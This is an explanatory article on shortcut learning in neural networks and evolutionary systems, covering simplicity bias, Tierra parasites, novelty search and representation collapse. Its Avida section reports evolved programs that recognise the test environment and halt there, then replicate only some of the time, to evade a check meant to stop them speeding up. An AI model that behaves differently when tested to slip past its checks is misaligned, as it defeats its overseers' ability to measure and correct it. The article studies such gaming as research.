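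The same thing happened with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours were the two features. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, which made it more available, ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle, even if its colour was the less reliable guide. This may help explain why image classifiers so often use backgrounds, which tend to fill more of a picture than the object does. On the Waterbirds dataset, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at classifying birds whose background didn't match their type.

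Hermann and colleagues also analysed a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In their approximation, the network favours the more available feature when that feature's amplification multiplied by a number μ is larger than the other feature's. μ rises with predictivity, and is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. Amplifying the less predictive feature about 1.24 times as much as the other would therefore tip the bias towards it. The theory gives only the direction of the bias, which could be very small at that point.

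Linear models showed little bias in these experiments. The worked example gave a different result because its two features are perfectly redundant. When the features are wrong on different examples, a linear model has a single best pair of weights, and tripling the size of a feature divides its best weight by three. Availability then affects only how quickly the model reaches its final solution. In a nonlinear network, availability can also change the solution itself.

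### Starving the intended feature

In the worked example, the intended feature's weight stopped at 0.1 because no error was left to correct. Without the shortcut, the weight would have grown to 1. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this effect. It proves that when every example in a class has one feature but only a fraction have a second, the common feature slows the learning of the rare one.

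With cross-entropy loss, each example's contribution to the parameter update is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m measures how strongly the output favours the correct label. When the output favours neither label, m is 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once a shortcut has raised m to 5, the factor is below 0.007, and the example hardly contributes to learning anything else.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points on a plane and a network of 500 hidden units. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the two classes, and the network uses both the horizontal and vertical positions of the points. After the points are shifted slightly, a straight line can separate the classes. The network then learns to use only the horizontal positions and reaches a negligible error.

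### Simplicity bias

Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions over complicated ones, which researchers call *simplicity bias*. They disagree about what "simple" means. Some count the straight pieces in the boundary between classes, while others measure how gradually the output varies, how many parameters the function needs, or the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that several of the definitions in use are not equivalent, while Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, expects them to be highly correlated except in specially constructed cases.

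Simplicity bias explains nothing if "simple" just means "what networks learn first", so experiments fix the measure of simplicity in advance. Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, describe one such experiment, published by Harshay Shah and colleagues in 2020. A network could classify points by one coordinate that needed a single cut, or by another that needed several because the classes alternated in three bands. The network used the single cut even when the banded coordinate separated the classes by a wider margin, which is further evidence that margins are not the whole explanation.

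The bias also has sources other than gradient descent. Lai and Jin cite work by Teney and colleagues, who found that networks with random weights favour simple functions before any training, in part because of activation functions such as ReLU. Other researchers have trained networks without gradients and achieved similar test accuracy. If a large share of the possible parameter settings produce simple functions, even a blind search is likely to find one of them.

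### Evolution finds common forms first

Evolution is much closer to a blind search. Biologists distinguish a *genotype*, the inherited code, from a *phenotype*, the form or behaviour the code produces. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), a review, lists properties that recur across many maps from genotypes to phenotypes. There are far more genotypes than phenotypes, and a few phenotypes have very many genotypes while most have few. The phenotypes with many genotypes also tend to be simple, meaning that they take less information to describe.

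A toy genotype shows one way a learner can reach the easy solution first. Suppose it has ten sites, each 0 or 1, so there are 1,024 possible genotypes. If a phenotype requires particular values at only two sites, 256 genotypes produce it. If it requires them at eight sites, only four do. Random variation therefore produces the first phenotype in one attempt out of four and the second in one out of 256. Each additional site a phenotype requires halves its chance of appearing.

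Researchers have derived a general upper limit of this kind, which *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) discusses for maps from inputs to outputs in general. It has the form

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b),

where P(x) is the probability that a random input produces output x, K(x) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and a and b depend on the map but not on x. The probability of an output therefore has a ceiling that falls exponentially as its complexity rises.

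Selection can act only on variants that exist, so if a simple and a complex solution have the same fitness, the simple one will usually appear first and spread, and the complex one will have no advantage when it appears. The networks that alternated between eating and abstaining fit this explanation because they needed almost no connections. But this is an inference, because Ellefsen and colleagues did not count how many wirings would have produced each behaviour.

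The bound sets only an upper limit on how common a phenotype can be, so a simple phenotype can still be rare. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) points out that what counts as simple depends heavily on the map. A designer who changes how a genome encodes a robot's controller may therefore change which gaits are easy to find.

A bias toward simple patterns can arise without selection. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* found it in the logistic map, a one-line formula that mathematicians use to study chaos, when trajectories were recorded as strings of zeros and ones. A self-organising system with no score may therefore produce simple patterns more often than complex ones. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) found that measurement noise gradually erased the effect.

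### Where the shortcut sits in a network

Starvation suggests that a network with a shortcut may still contain the intended feature but give it little weight. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured where in a network a shortcut causes damage. They divided four image-classification architectures into six blocks of layers each and trained them on clean data or on data with a shortcut. In one task, the shortcut was a handwritten digit in the corner of each photograph that usually matched its class. In the other tasks, it was the background in Waterbirds and the link between sex and hair colour in CelebA.

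When a strong watermark revealed the class in 127 of every 128 training pictures, the error on clean pictures rose from 7.2% to 52.4% for VGG-11, the worst-affected architecture, and from 1.9% to 11.6% for ConvNeXt-T, the most robust.

To find out which blocks were responsible for the extra error, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained pairs of networks that shared some blocks. The remaining blocks of one network learned from clean pictures, while those of the other learned from pictures with the shortcut. In the watermark task, almost none of the extra error appeared when only the last block learned from the shortcut pictures, because that block cannot use a watermark that earlier blocks have not encoded.

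In the reverse test, the first five blocks learned from the shortcut pictures and only the last learned from clean ones. With the strongest shortcuts, this removed 67% to 88% of the extra error, depending on the task and architecture. Most of the information needed for the intended solution was therefore still in the network, but the last block was not using it properly. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they began with many useful features, which may have made the intended ones easier to recover.

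No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. The vision transformer, one of the four architectures, encoded the watermark mostly in its second and third blocks but the CelebA shortcut mostly in its fifth. Task and architecture together explained more than 80% of the variation in where the models encoded the shortcut.

### Training examples as players in a game

So far, each training step has used an average over the whole training set. In practice, most training uses *stochastic gradient descent*, which computes each step from a small random batch. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that this difference affects shortcut learning.

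One model treats each training example as a player that chooses between two strategies, pulling the parameters towards a part of the network that detects the intended feature or towards a part that detects the shortcut. Its payoff is the fall in its own error after an update, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. An example gets a higher payoff when it pulls in the same direction as the others, so the game has two equilibria, one where every example favours the intended feature and one where every example favours the shortcut. Small random changes of strategy eventually make one equilibrium far more likely than the other.

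Under the paper's assumptions, training on the full dataset leads to the shortcut equilibrium, while training on small batches leads to the intended one. Most examples favour the shortcut early on, so those that favour the intended feature are always outnumbered in a full-dataset update. In a small batch, they are sometimes the majority, and favouring the intended feature then succeeds as a strategy.

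Li and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured pictures, where colour matched the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25.43% of the variation in the raw data, compared with 16.61% for the digit group, so it was easier to pick up. Accuracy on new pictures was 97.10% after training on the full dataset at once and 98.06% after training in batches of 128. The examples' gradients separated clearly by colour after full-dataset training, but by digit group after small-batch training.

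The evidence is rather thin. The accuracy gap is less than one percentage point, and it was measured on test pictures in which colour was still a useful guide, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if the colours flipped. The theory also assumes that separate parts of the network detect the two features. Li and colleagues did find that three neurons in the last hidden layer served the digit task and a different one served the colour task, but only in one small network with 32 neurons in that layer. Small batches are also unlikely to prevent shortcuts in general, because most of the networks known to have learned shortcuts were trained with them.

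### Isn't simplicity bias what makes learning work?

A preference for simple solutions usually helps a learner. A large network could memorise its training data and fail on everything else, but this seldom happens, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites a large body of work that attributes this to simplicity bias.

Paren reports an experiment in which each input was a string of 16 bits, and the label depended on whether the number of ones in a hidden set of eight positions was odd or even. After training on 8,000 of the 65,536 possible strings, about an eighth, both a plain network and a Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) classified new strings perfectly. Countless other functions fit the same 8,000 examples, so the networks must have had a bias towards the right one.

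The bias became a problem when Paren added five easier features, which each depended on only a few bits but were right just 60% of the time. A sixth feature was always right but could depend on many more bits. With 8,000 training examples, both networks reached about 99.9% training accuracy, yet in most versions they struggled to use the perfect feature once its string was ten bits or longer. They could combine the weak features with memorised examples, so little error remained to drive them towards the real rule.

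Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict which of these outcomes to expect. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A solution costs a fixed number of bits to describe, plus some extra bits for each example it predicts imperfectly. With N examples, the learner picks the solution that minimises

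description length + N × extra bits per example.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.21 bits per example. The intended rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.01. A third solution takes 2,100 bits and wastes nothing, because it also recognises where each picture came from and uses the quirks of that source. These invented figures give the following totals:

| Training examples | Shortcut | Intended rule | Source-specific rule | Cheapest |
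|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 310 | 1,110 | 2,100 | Shortcut |
| 20,000 | 4,300 | 1,300 | 2,100 | Intended rule |
| 200,000 | 42,100 | 3,100 | 2,100 | Source-specific rule |

The learner adopts the intended rule when it has between 5,000 and 100,000 examples. With fewer, simplicity bias does harm because it favours the shortcut. Within the range, the same bias helps by keeping the learner from adopting the complicated rule, which would fail on pictures from a new source. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and report that real networks moved between solutions in the predicted order.

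The training method also affects which solution a network learns first. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent, which has a simplicity bias and tends to learn the strongest feature first, with Muon, which learns features at more equal rates. Each training picture showed a handwritten digit and one lit pixel whose position identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent was better at recognising digits without the pixel, because the digit's shape was the stronger feature. When the pixel was bright, the network trained with Muon did better. Removing the simplicity bias therefore does not remove the shortcut, and with a faint pixel it made the network rely on the shortcut earlier.

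Simplicity bias can prevent a network from finding a rule even when no shortcut competes with it. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that Transformers favour functions whose output rarely changes when a single input bit flips, and that this makes some rules harder for them to learn from noisy inputs.

Simplicity bias helps when the intended solution is the simplest one that satisfies the training signal, and hurts when a simpler solution also satisfies it. A weak signal makes the second case more likely. A model trained to agree with its own answers may also entrench whatever it learned first.

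## Does removing the objective remove the problem?

One possible remedy for shortcuts that satisfy a score without achieving what the designer wanted is to remove the score. Cisneros gives two reasons to try this. Objectives are hard to define, as the walking robot showed, and they can be counterproductive, because the route to a difficult goal often begins in a direction that looks wrong. Cisneros expects a learner with no predefined objective to keep developing new features and to solve problems without guidance towards the solutions.

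Channon and Damper make a similar case for evolution in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*. They distinguish artificial selection, in which an external fitness function determines what survives, from natural selection, which comes only from the system's own dynamics. Artificial selection can select only for what someone has specified, and some things are very hard to specify. They cite Zaera, Cliff and Bruten, who tried to evolve simulated fish that swim in schools and failed, apparently because they could not write a score that captured schooling. Zaera and colleagues concluded that writing such a score can be at least as difficult as designing the fish's controller by hand.

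Removing the objective eliminates one kind of trap. But something still determines which variants persist, and systems without an objective find shortcuts that satisfy it instead.

### Parasites in Tierra

In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer whose memory held a population of programs that copied themselves. Ray wrote the first program by hand. Random mutations altered its descendants, and the system freed memory by deleting the oldest programs and those that caused the most errors. The programs had no task. Ray expected to tinker, perhaps for years, before anything interesting happened, but Lehman and colleagues recount that complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

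Some of the new programs were parasites. They had lost almost half their code, including the part that does the copying, and they reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code.

This was possible because Tierra programs mark places in memory with short patterns of bits, called templates, instead of referring to them by number. An instruction that needs a place searches outward through memory for the right pattern. Ray's original program used templates to find its own beginning and end, calculated its length, and reserved that much memory for a child. It then called a copying procedure in the later part of its code, marked by the template 1100.

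Channon and Damper point out that one changed bit can turn this program into a parasite. If the template 1100 becomes 1110, it matches the template that marks the program's end. The program then measures its length only up to that point, so its children lack the copying procedure. When a child calls 1100, the search finds no match in the child's own code and continues into a neighbour's copying procedure, which the child then runs. The child is also shorter than its neighbour, so it takes less time to copy.

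Tierra selects programs that get copied, and a parasite gets copied even though it cannot do the copying itself. Alone in memory, it would leave no offspring. Parasites therefore could not displace their hosts, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey.

Hosts also became immune, which again takes only one changed bit. When the altered host's copying procedure finishes, it jumps to the instructions that measure the host's own position and length instead of handing control back. A parasite that runs this procedure gets one copy of itself, and after that its processor time goes to copying the host.

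Tierra still reflected some of its designer's preferences. Channon and Damper call the rule for deleting programs "a degree of artificial selection". They also think the ecology is less impressive than it first seemed, because changing two bits reproduces its most striking results and the template search accounts for the rest. Ray did not design the parasites, but a single mutation could produce them in the language he created.

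Channon and Damper then built their own world, Geb, in which organisms with small neural networks move, fight and reproduce on a grid. Geb has no fitness function, but natural selection also reached the easy solutions first. In every run they had made, the first species to dominate turned in circles while trying to fight and reproduce at the same time. An attacker needed exact timing to get past the spinning, and offspring usually appeared out of the attacker's path. Even simpler strategies, such as always moving forward and killing, had dominated before that.

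### Ofria's test

Ray could welcome whatever appeared in Tierra, but Charles Ofria needed a particular result from Avida, another population of self-copying programs. Avida gives a program more processor time if it performs certain computations on input numbers, and the extra time lets it copy itself faster.

Ofria was studying organisms that live with high mutation rates. These organisms can benefit from performing the rewarded tasks and from having a genome that mutations seldom damage. To study the second benefit more directly, Ofria tried to stop replication rates from improving. Each time a mutation arose, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and left the others in the population.

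Replication rates remained constant at first, as planned, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment supplied the same inputs every time, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate at all, but in the population they replicated faster than their ancestors had.

The organisms need no foresight to do this. A mutation that makes an organism halt on the test inputs lets it pass the test, and does it little harm in the population if those inputs are rare there. The test then fails to detect any later mutation that speeds up its descendants. Because the test deleted organisms that were fast everywhere, while competition favoured those that were fast in the population, the combined effect was to favour organisms that were fast in the population but not in the test.

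Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs, drawn from the same distribution as those in the population. This helped, but replication rates kept improving. The organisms now used the randomness in their inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time.

Suppose a task doubles an organism's speed and the organism performs it half the time. It has an even chance of passing the test by not performing the task, and if it passes, it averages one and a half times its old speed in the population. The test therefore favoured organisms that performed the task only some of the time, because those that always performed it would never pass and those that never performed it would gain no speed.

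The solution was to track replication rates along each lineage and delete, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms were now measured under the same conditions in which they competed, so there was no difference for them to exploit.

Lehman and colleagues classify this case as a misspecified fitness function, although Ofria had specified an outcome to prevent rather than a goal. Avida also does not purely represent evolution without an objective, because it rewards tasks with processor time. But the evasion did not depend on that particular reward, since any mutation that speeds up copying would have spread if the test failed to detect it.

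### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both begin with a hand-written program that can copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) begins with random bytes. Its main system is a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long, in a minimal language with ten instructions. The computer never scores the programs. In each round it pairs them at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as a single program and splits it in two again. Code and data occupy the same bytes, so a running program can overwrite itself and its partner.

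In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup of programs within 16,000 rounds. A replicator copies itself over the program it is paired with, leaving two replicators. Because the number of programs is fixed, every new copy destroys another program, and this competition for space acts as the selection signal.

The replicators took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds, so they were seldom present from the start. They also took over in about half the runs without random mutation, so they didn't need it to arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

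Two years later, members of the same Google team qualified this. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a detector that can recognise a replicator before it spreads, and compared the soup with a process that generates random programs and tests each one.

| Source of programs | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
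| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |

Random generation found replicators more slowly than the soup when all bytes were equally likely, but about eleven times as fast when the researchers enriched the mixture with instructions. The comparison shows that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find replicators. It does not show that random generation is always faster, because the researchers chose the enriched mixture knowing which bytes were instructions. Interaction was still necessary for a replicator to take over, because a replicator has nothing to overwrite when each program is treated separately. Even with interaction, when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted one working replicator in a random soup, replicators took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time.

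Nothing in such a system favours replicators that a researcher would find interesting. In an earlier system by Walter Fontana, the programs were functions that took other functions as input and returned new ones. The whole population often converged on the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. Applying one identity function to another produces a third. The population collapsed in this way even though the system had no objective, and some experiments explicitly prohibited the identity function to avoid it. That prohibition is a small piece of specification, and it shows that the researchers had preferences about the outcome.

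Whether a trivial replicator hinders more elaborate ones depends on the programming language. With the instruction set of the Intel 8080, an early microprocessor, the replicators always seemed to consist of the same two bytes repeated. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a more elaborate replicator that copies itself in a loop, and suggest this may be because the two-byte ones work so well. In a version of the language Forth, however, programs that copy all of their code soon developed from a single byte that can copy itself.

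In another language, SUBLEQ, no replicators arose even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. When they planted one in the soup, replicators often took over quickly. The soup could therefore sustain replicators but was very unlikely to produce one, which fits the general rule that the more a solution requires, the less often random variation finds it.

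### The case for novelty

Novelty, like survival, can replace an objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that pursuing an objective can prevent a search from reaching it. They compare such problems to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. The wearer has to push the fingers together before they can come free, so a score that rewarded distance between the fingers would penalise the necessary first step.

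Lehman and Stanley call this kind of problem *deceptive* and the intermediate solutions on the way to a goal *stepping stones*. In their view, objectives cause trouble because stepping stones often do not resemble the goal. For example, a two-legged robot needs to swing its legs back and forth to walk, but its first attempts at swinging will probably make it fall. A score for distance may instead favour a robot that topples as far forward as it can. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the objective, the less information its score gives about which way to go.

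The idea came from an accident on Picbreeder, a platform where people breed pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they like. Stanley was breeding variations on an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and a few selections later the picture was a car. Someone trying to breed a car would be unlikely to have chosen an alien face as a parent.

*Novelty search* is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that rewards new behaviour instead of fitness. The designer first chooses a way to describe behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up, and a measure of distance between two descriptions. The algorithm keeps an archive of past behaviours that were highly novel when they appeared. It then gives each new candidate x the score

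ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours closest to x in the archive and the current population. With k = 3, a candidate whose nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3 scores 2. A candidate whose nearest neighbours are at distances 10, 11 and 12 scores 11, so it is more likely to reproduce. If a score exceeds a threshold, the candidate's behaviour enters the archive, and later candidates that behave the same way earn less.

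Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze in a limited time. It could sense the distance to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal, and evolution built the neural network that steered it. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, another rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots had finished, and a third chose parents at random. The mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal, and in the hard maze the robots had to explore places with much lower fitness before they could reach the goal.

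| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, without two outer walls | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and the fitness-based search needed 56,334. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than choosing parents at random. The algorithm was otherwise the same in each version, so the reward accounts for the difference. But Lehman and Stanley designed the maze to be deceptive, and the result does not show how many practical problems resemble it.

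The last row of the table shows that novelty search can also produce shortcuts. With two outer walls gone, a robot could leave the maze for the empty space around it, where a slightly different heading was enough to reach a new place. In the closed maze, reaching a new place had often required navigating around walls. Restoring the objective did not help either, since the difference between 5 and 2 successes in 100 is not statistically significant.

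The choice of behaviour measure also brings in some of the designer's knowledge. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its final position because the task is to reach a certain location. When they used its distance from the goal instead, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. This measure treats robots in different parts of the maze as the same if they are equally far from the goal, so the search can overlook a useful stepping stone because another robot reached a dead end at the same distance. A crude measure can still work if it distinguishes distant places. With the maze divided into 16 squares, the search took about three times as long as before but still did far better than the fitness-based search.

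The program still used the objective to determine when to stop, by checking whether each robot had come within five units of the goal.

A second experiment suggests that the advantage of novelty search extends beyond mazes. Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Across 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best selected for distance walked 6.8 metres. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

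Lehman and Stanley do not claim that novelty search is better in general. It does not tend to refine a solution once it finds one, and they expect it to struggle when the range of possible behaviours is too large. Novelty can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a learner can find unintended ways to collect it.

### Gaits that do without feet

Some algorithms search for both variety and quality. In MAP-Elites, the designer chooses several features of behaviour, and the algorithm searches for the best candidate for every combination of their values. A slow but unusual gait can survive because it competes only with gaits of the same kind.

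In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injury. The features were the fractions of time that each foot touched the ground, and the algorithm searched in a simulator for the fastest gait for each combination. A damaged robot could then use this collection to find, in less than two minutes, a gait that still worked. The algorithm also found a gait in which no foot ever touched the ground, a combination the team had assumed was impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. Its feet's initial contact with the ground did not count, because the measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second.

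A more recent result came from removing a constraint. In a standard test for learning algorithms, a simulated humanoid has to move forward as fast as possible, and the trial ends if its torso drops below a certain height. This rule saves computing time. It also makes learning easier, because the penalties a robot collects while thrashing on the floor would otherwise obscure the value of the good steps it took before falling.

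In 2024 Batra and colleagues were using an algorithm based on novelty search to collect humanoid gaits that differed in how long each foot touched the ground. They told Dharna and colleagues that when they removed the height limit to see what the algorithm would find, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. Its feet almost never touched the ground.

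The two collections of anecdotes judge these gaits differently, even though Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both. Lehman and colleagues list the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions". Dharna and colleagues call the humanoid's hip-sliding an exploit and say the six-legged robot's gait was similar. They also say the humanoid exploited bugs in the physics engine, but the account they quote from Batra and colleagues mentions no bug. A body on the floor can move itself with its hips without breaking any law of physics, unlike the simulated swimmers that gained speed from arithmetic errors.

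"Exploit" makes more sense in relation to people's expectation that a humanoid should walk upright. The height limit had enforced that expectation. After Batra and colleagues removed the limit, nothing in the task required the robot to stand, and sliding counted as a new kind of gait under the foot-contact measure.

The same behaviour can be judged a shortcut or a useful repair, depending on whether the experimenters meant to impose the limitation it overcomes. In another experiment with MAP-Elites, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm only to push a small box around clumsily. The algorithm found a way to hit the box that forced the fingers open and made them grip it. Lehman and colleagues say that this undermined the experimenters' intent. If the gripper had broken by accident, the same movement would have been a welcome repair.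 In an earlier project, a bug had disabled the main motor of a simulated arm. Evolution produced an arm that whipped its elbow around and used the momentum to turn towards its target, and the collection presents this partly as an impressive way to cope with a fault.

### Selection without an objective

The best argument for dropping the objective is that a score can reward dead ends, as it did in the hard maze. Pressure to improve quickly can also damage a population's ability to keep improving. When researchers let a population evolve its own mutation rate, they expected better results, but the rate evolved to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms that did not mutate had healthier offspring in the short run, and the population then stopped adapting. Lehman and colleagues report that this effect goes away when evolution is not driven by short-term gains in fitness.

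The same case shows why removing an objective is not enough. Nobody had asked for a low mutation rate, but it spread because it helped lineages persist. This form of selection operates whether or not the designer adds a score. Early attempts to evolve computer programs had a related problem because the programs filled up with code that did nothing. A random change to such a program is more likely to hit useless code and leave the offspring intact. The programs grew so large that evolution became very slow.

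A designer who gives up the objective still makes choices that favour some outcomes over others. These choices included the template system and the rule for deleting programs in Tierra, the walls and the measure of behaviour in the mazes, and the physics and the height limit for the humanoid. Such choices can be harder to examine than a fitness function because nobody wrote them down as goals. Ofria, by contrast, could compare the replication rates with the plan and see that something was wrong.

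### When nobody asked for anything

If the designer asked for no particular behaviour, one could argue that nothing can have gone wrong. This seems right for the hip-sliding humanoid, since Batra and colleagues wanted to see what their algorithm would find. The gait would be a failure only for someone who wanted a robot that walks.

Tierra's parasites are harder to classify. They fit the definition of a shortcut if the desired ability is self-replication, because they spread without it. But Ray hoped for an interesting and alien tree of life, and by that standard the parasites were a striking success.

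People who build open-ended systems usually hope the systems will keep producing new and more complex forms. Typically, the systems fail by stopping. Lehman and Stanley write that Tierra and similar systems all struggle to keep producing novelty. Channon and Damper noted that nobody had reported new phenomena from Tierra for several years, and that few people expected more without further changes to the system. Programs can keep copying themselves indefinitely without becoming more complex, so a population can perfectly satisfy the signal that selects it without producing what its designer hoped for.

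Rewarding novelty directly can still produce behaviour that people find uninteresting. In the maze, novelty search could continue long after a robot had reached the goal, producing controllers that stop at slightly different points. Each would be new, and some might be complex, but Lehman and Stanley admit that a human observer would find them underwhelming. They conclude that complexity is not enough and that people also want it to be interesting, a quality nobody knows how to define.

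One response is to let a trained model judge what is interesting. The innovation engine, an algorithm that evolves images, does this with neural networks. A juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming accepted some of the engine's images and gave them an award. Later systems have used language models in a similar role. But a model's judgement is also a score, so this approach brings back an objective that evolution can satisfy in unintended ways.

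## What shortcuts appear when a system learns from its own predictions or curiosity?

A designer who cannot specify a score can let the learner compute one from its own data. A network can be scored on how well it predicts one part of a picture from another, and an agent can reward itself for reaching situations it failed to predict. But such a learner often influences what it predicts as well as its predictions, so it can improve its score either by learning about the world or by making its task easier.

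### Collapse to a constant

*Self-supervised learning* means training on a task whose answers come from the data themselves. In one common version, a program makes two altered copies, or *views*, of each picture by cropping it and changing its colours. A network called an *encoder* turns each view into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Training pulls the two embeddings of a picture together, so that the encoder should keep what the views share, such as the dog that appears in both crops. If f is the encoder and x₁ and x₂ are the two views, the error for one picture is the squared distance

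‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖².

An encoder that ignores its input and always returns the same list c has an error of ‖c − c‖² = 0, the lowest possible. This is called *representation collapse*, and the resulting embeddings are useless for telling a dog from a car.

When an encoder is trained only to give two views of a picture the same embedding, gradient descent tends to move towards giving every picture the same embedding. Suppose the encoder multiplies its input by a weight w, and the two views are the numbers 3 and 2. The error is (3w − 2w)² = w². With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w by 0.8, so after ten steps w is about a tenth of its original size, and the distance between any two pictures' embeddings has shrunk by the same factor. A language model trained to match its own majority answer can collapse in a similar way.

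*Contrastive learning* prevents this by also requiring the encoder to keep different pictures apart. A typical error for one view is

−log [e^(s⁺/τ) / Σᵢ e^(sᵢ/τ)],

where s⁺ is its similarity to the other view of the same picture, the sum covers that view and views of other pictures, and τ is a constant. With 256 candidates, a constant encoder finds them all equally similar and has an error of log 256, or about 5.5. If the encoder gives the matching view a similarity of 1 and the others 0, the error is about 0.01 when τ is 0.1. Collapse is therefore no longer the best solution. The disadvantage is that the encoder needs many other pictures for comparison, and some contrastive methods work well only with batches of about 4,096.

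### Blocking the path to collapse

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) describes SimSiam, a method that learns without comparing different pictures. A small extra network, called a predictor, takes the embedding of one view of a picture and is trained to match the embedding of the other view. A *stop-gradient* treats the second embedding as a fixed target during the update, so training can move the prediction towards the target but not the reverse.

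Chen and He trained the encoder on ImageNet without labels, then trained a simple classifier on its embeddings to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It was right 67.7% of the time. When they removed only the stop-gradient, the training error quickly fell to its lowest possible value, the encoder gave every picture the same embedding, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%, the same as guessing.

Even with the stop-gradient, a constant encoder would have the lowest possible error. The stop-gradient changes the path training takes, so researchers cannot tell a good encoder from a collapsed one by the error alone. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026), a network learned to classify handwritten digits by matching embeddings of pictures and labels. With a stop-gradient, it avoided collapse and reached high accuracy, but its training error stayed above the extremely low values it reached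 without one.

The stop-gradient works only if the predictor is also present. In the example with views 3 and 2, treating each output in turn as fixed gives gradients of 6w and −4w, which average to w. This is half the original gradient of 2w, so the weight still shrinks, but half as fast. Chen and He make the same argument for their own error function, and their accuracy without the predictor was again 0.1%. They hypothesise that SimSiam alternates between solving two problems, one for the encoder and one for a hidden set of targets.

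A more direct approach is to penalise collapse itself. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, add two terms to the matching error. The variance term looks at each position in the embedding and measures how much its value varies across a batch of pictures. The penalty for position j is

max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + 0.0001)),

which is 0.99 when the value never changes and 0 when its standard deviation is at least about 1. An encoder could avoid this penalty by copying one varying number into every position, so a covariance term penalises positions that vary together. On ImageNet, a classifier trained on VICReg's embeddings reached 73.2%, compared with 76.5% for a network of the same type trained with labels.

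Bardes and colleagues call it crucial to penalise low standard deviation rather than low variance. The gradient of a variance penalty shrinks as the embeddings shrink, so they concluded that the embeddings would collapse. In *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, Dizayee (2026) tested this with different penalty weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.

| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy, standard deviation penalised | Accuracy, variance penalised |
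|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | collapsed | not tested |
| 0.01 | 76.6% | not tested |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | collapsed |
| 0.3 | 88.2% | collapsed |
| 0.5 | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| 1 (default) | 89.6% | 89.5% |

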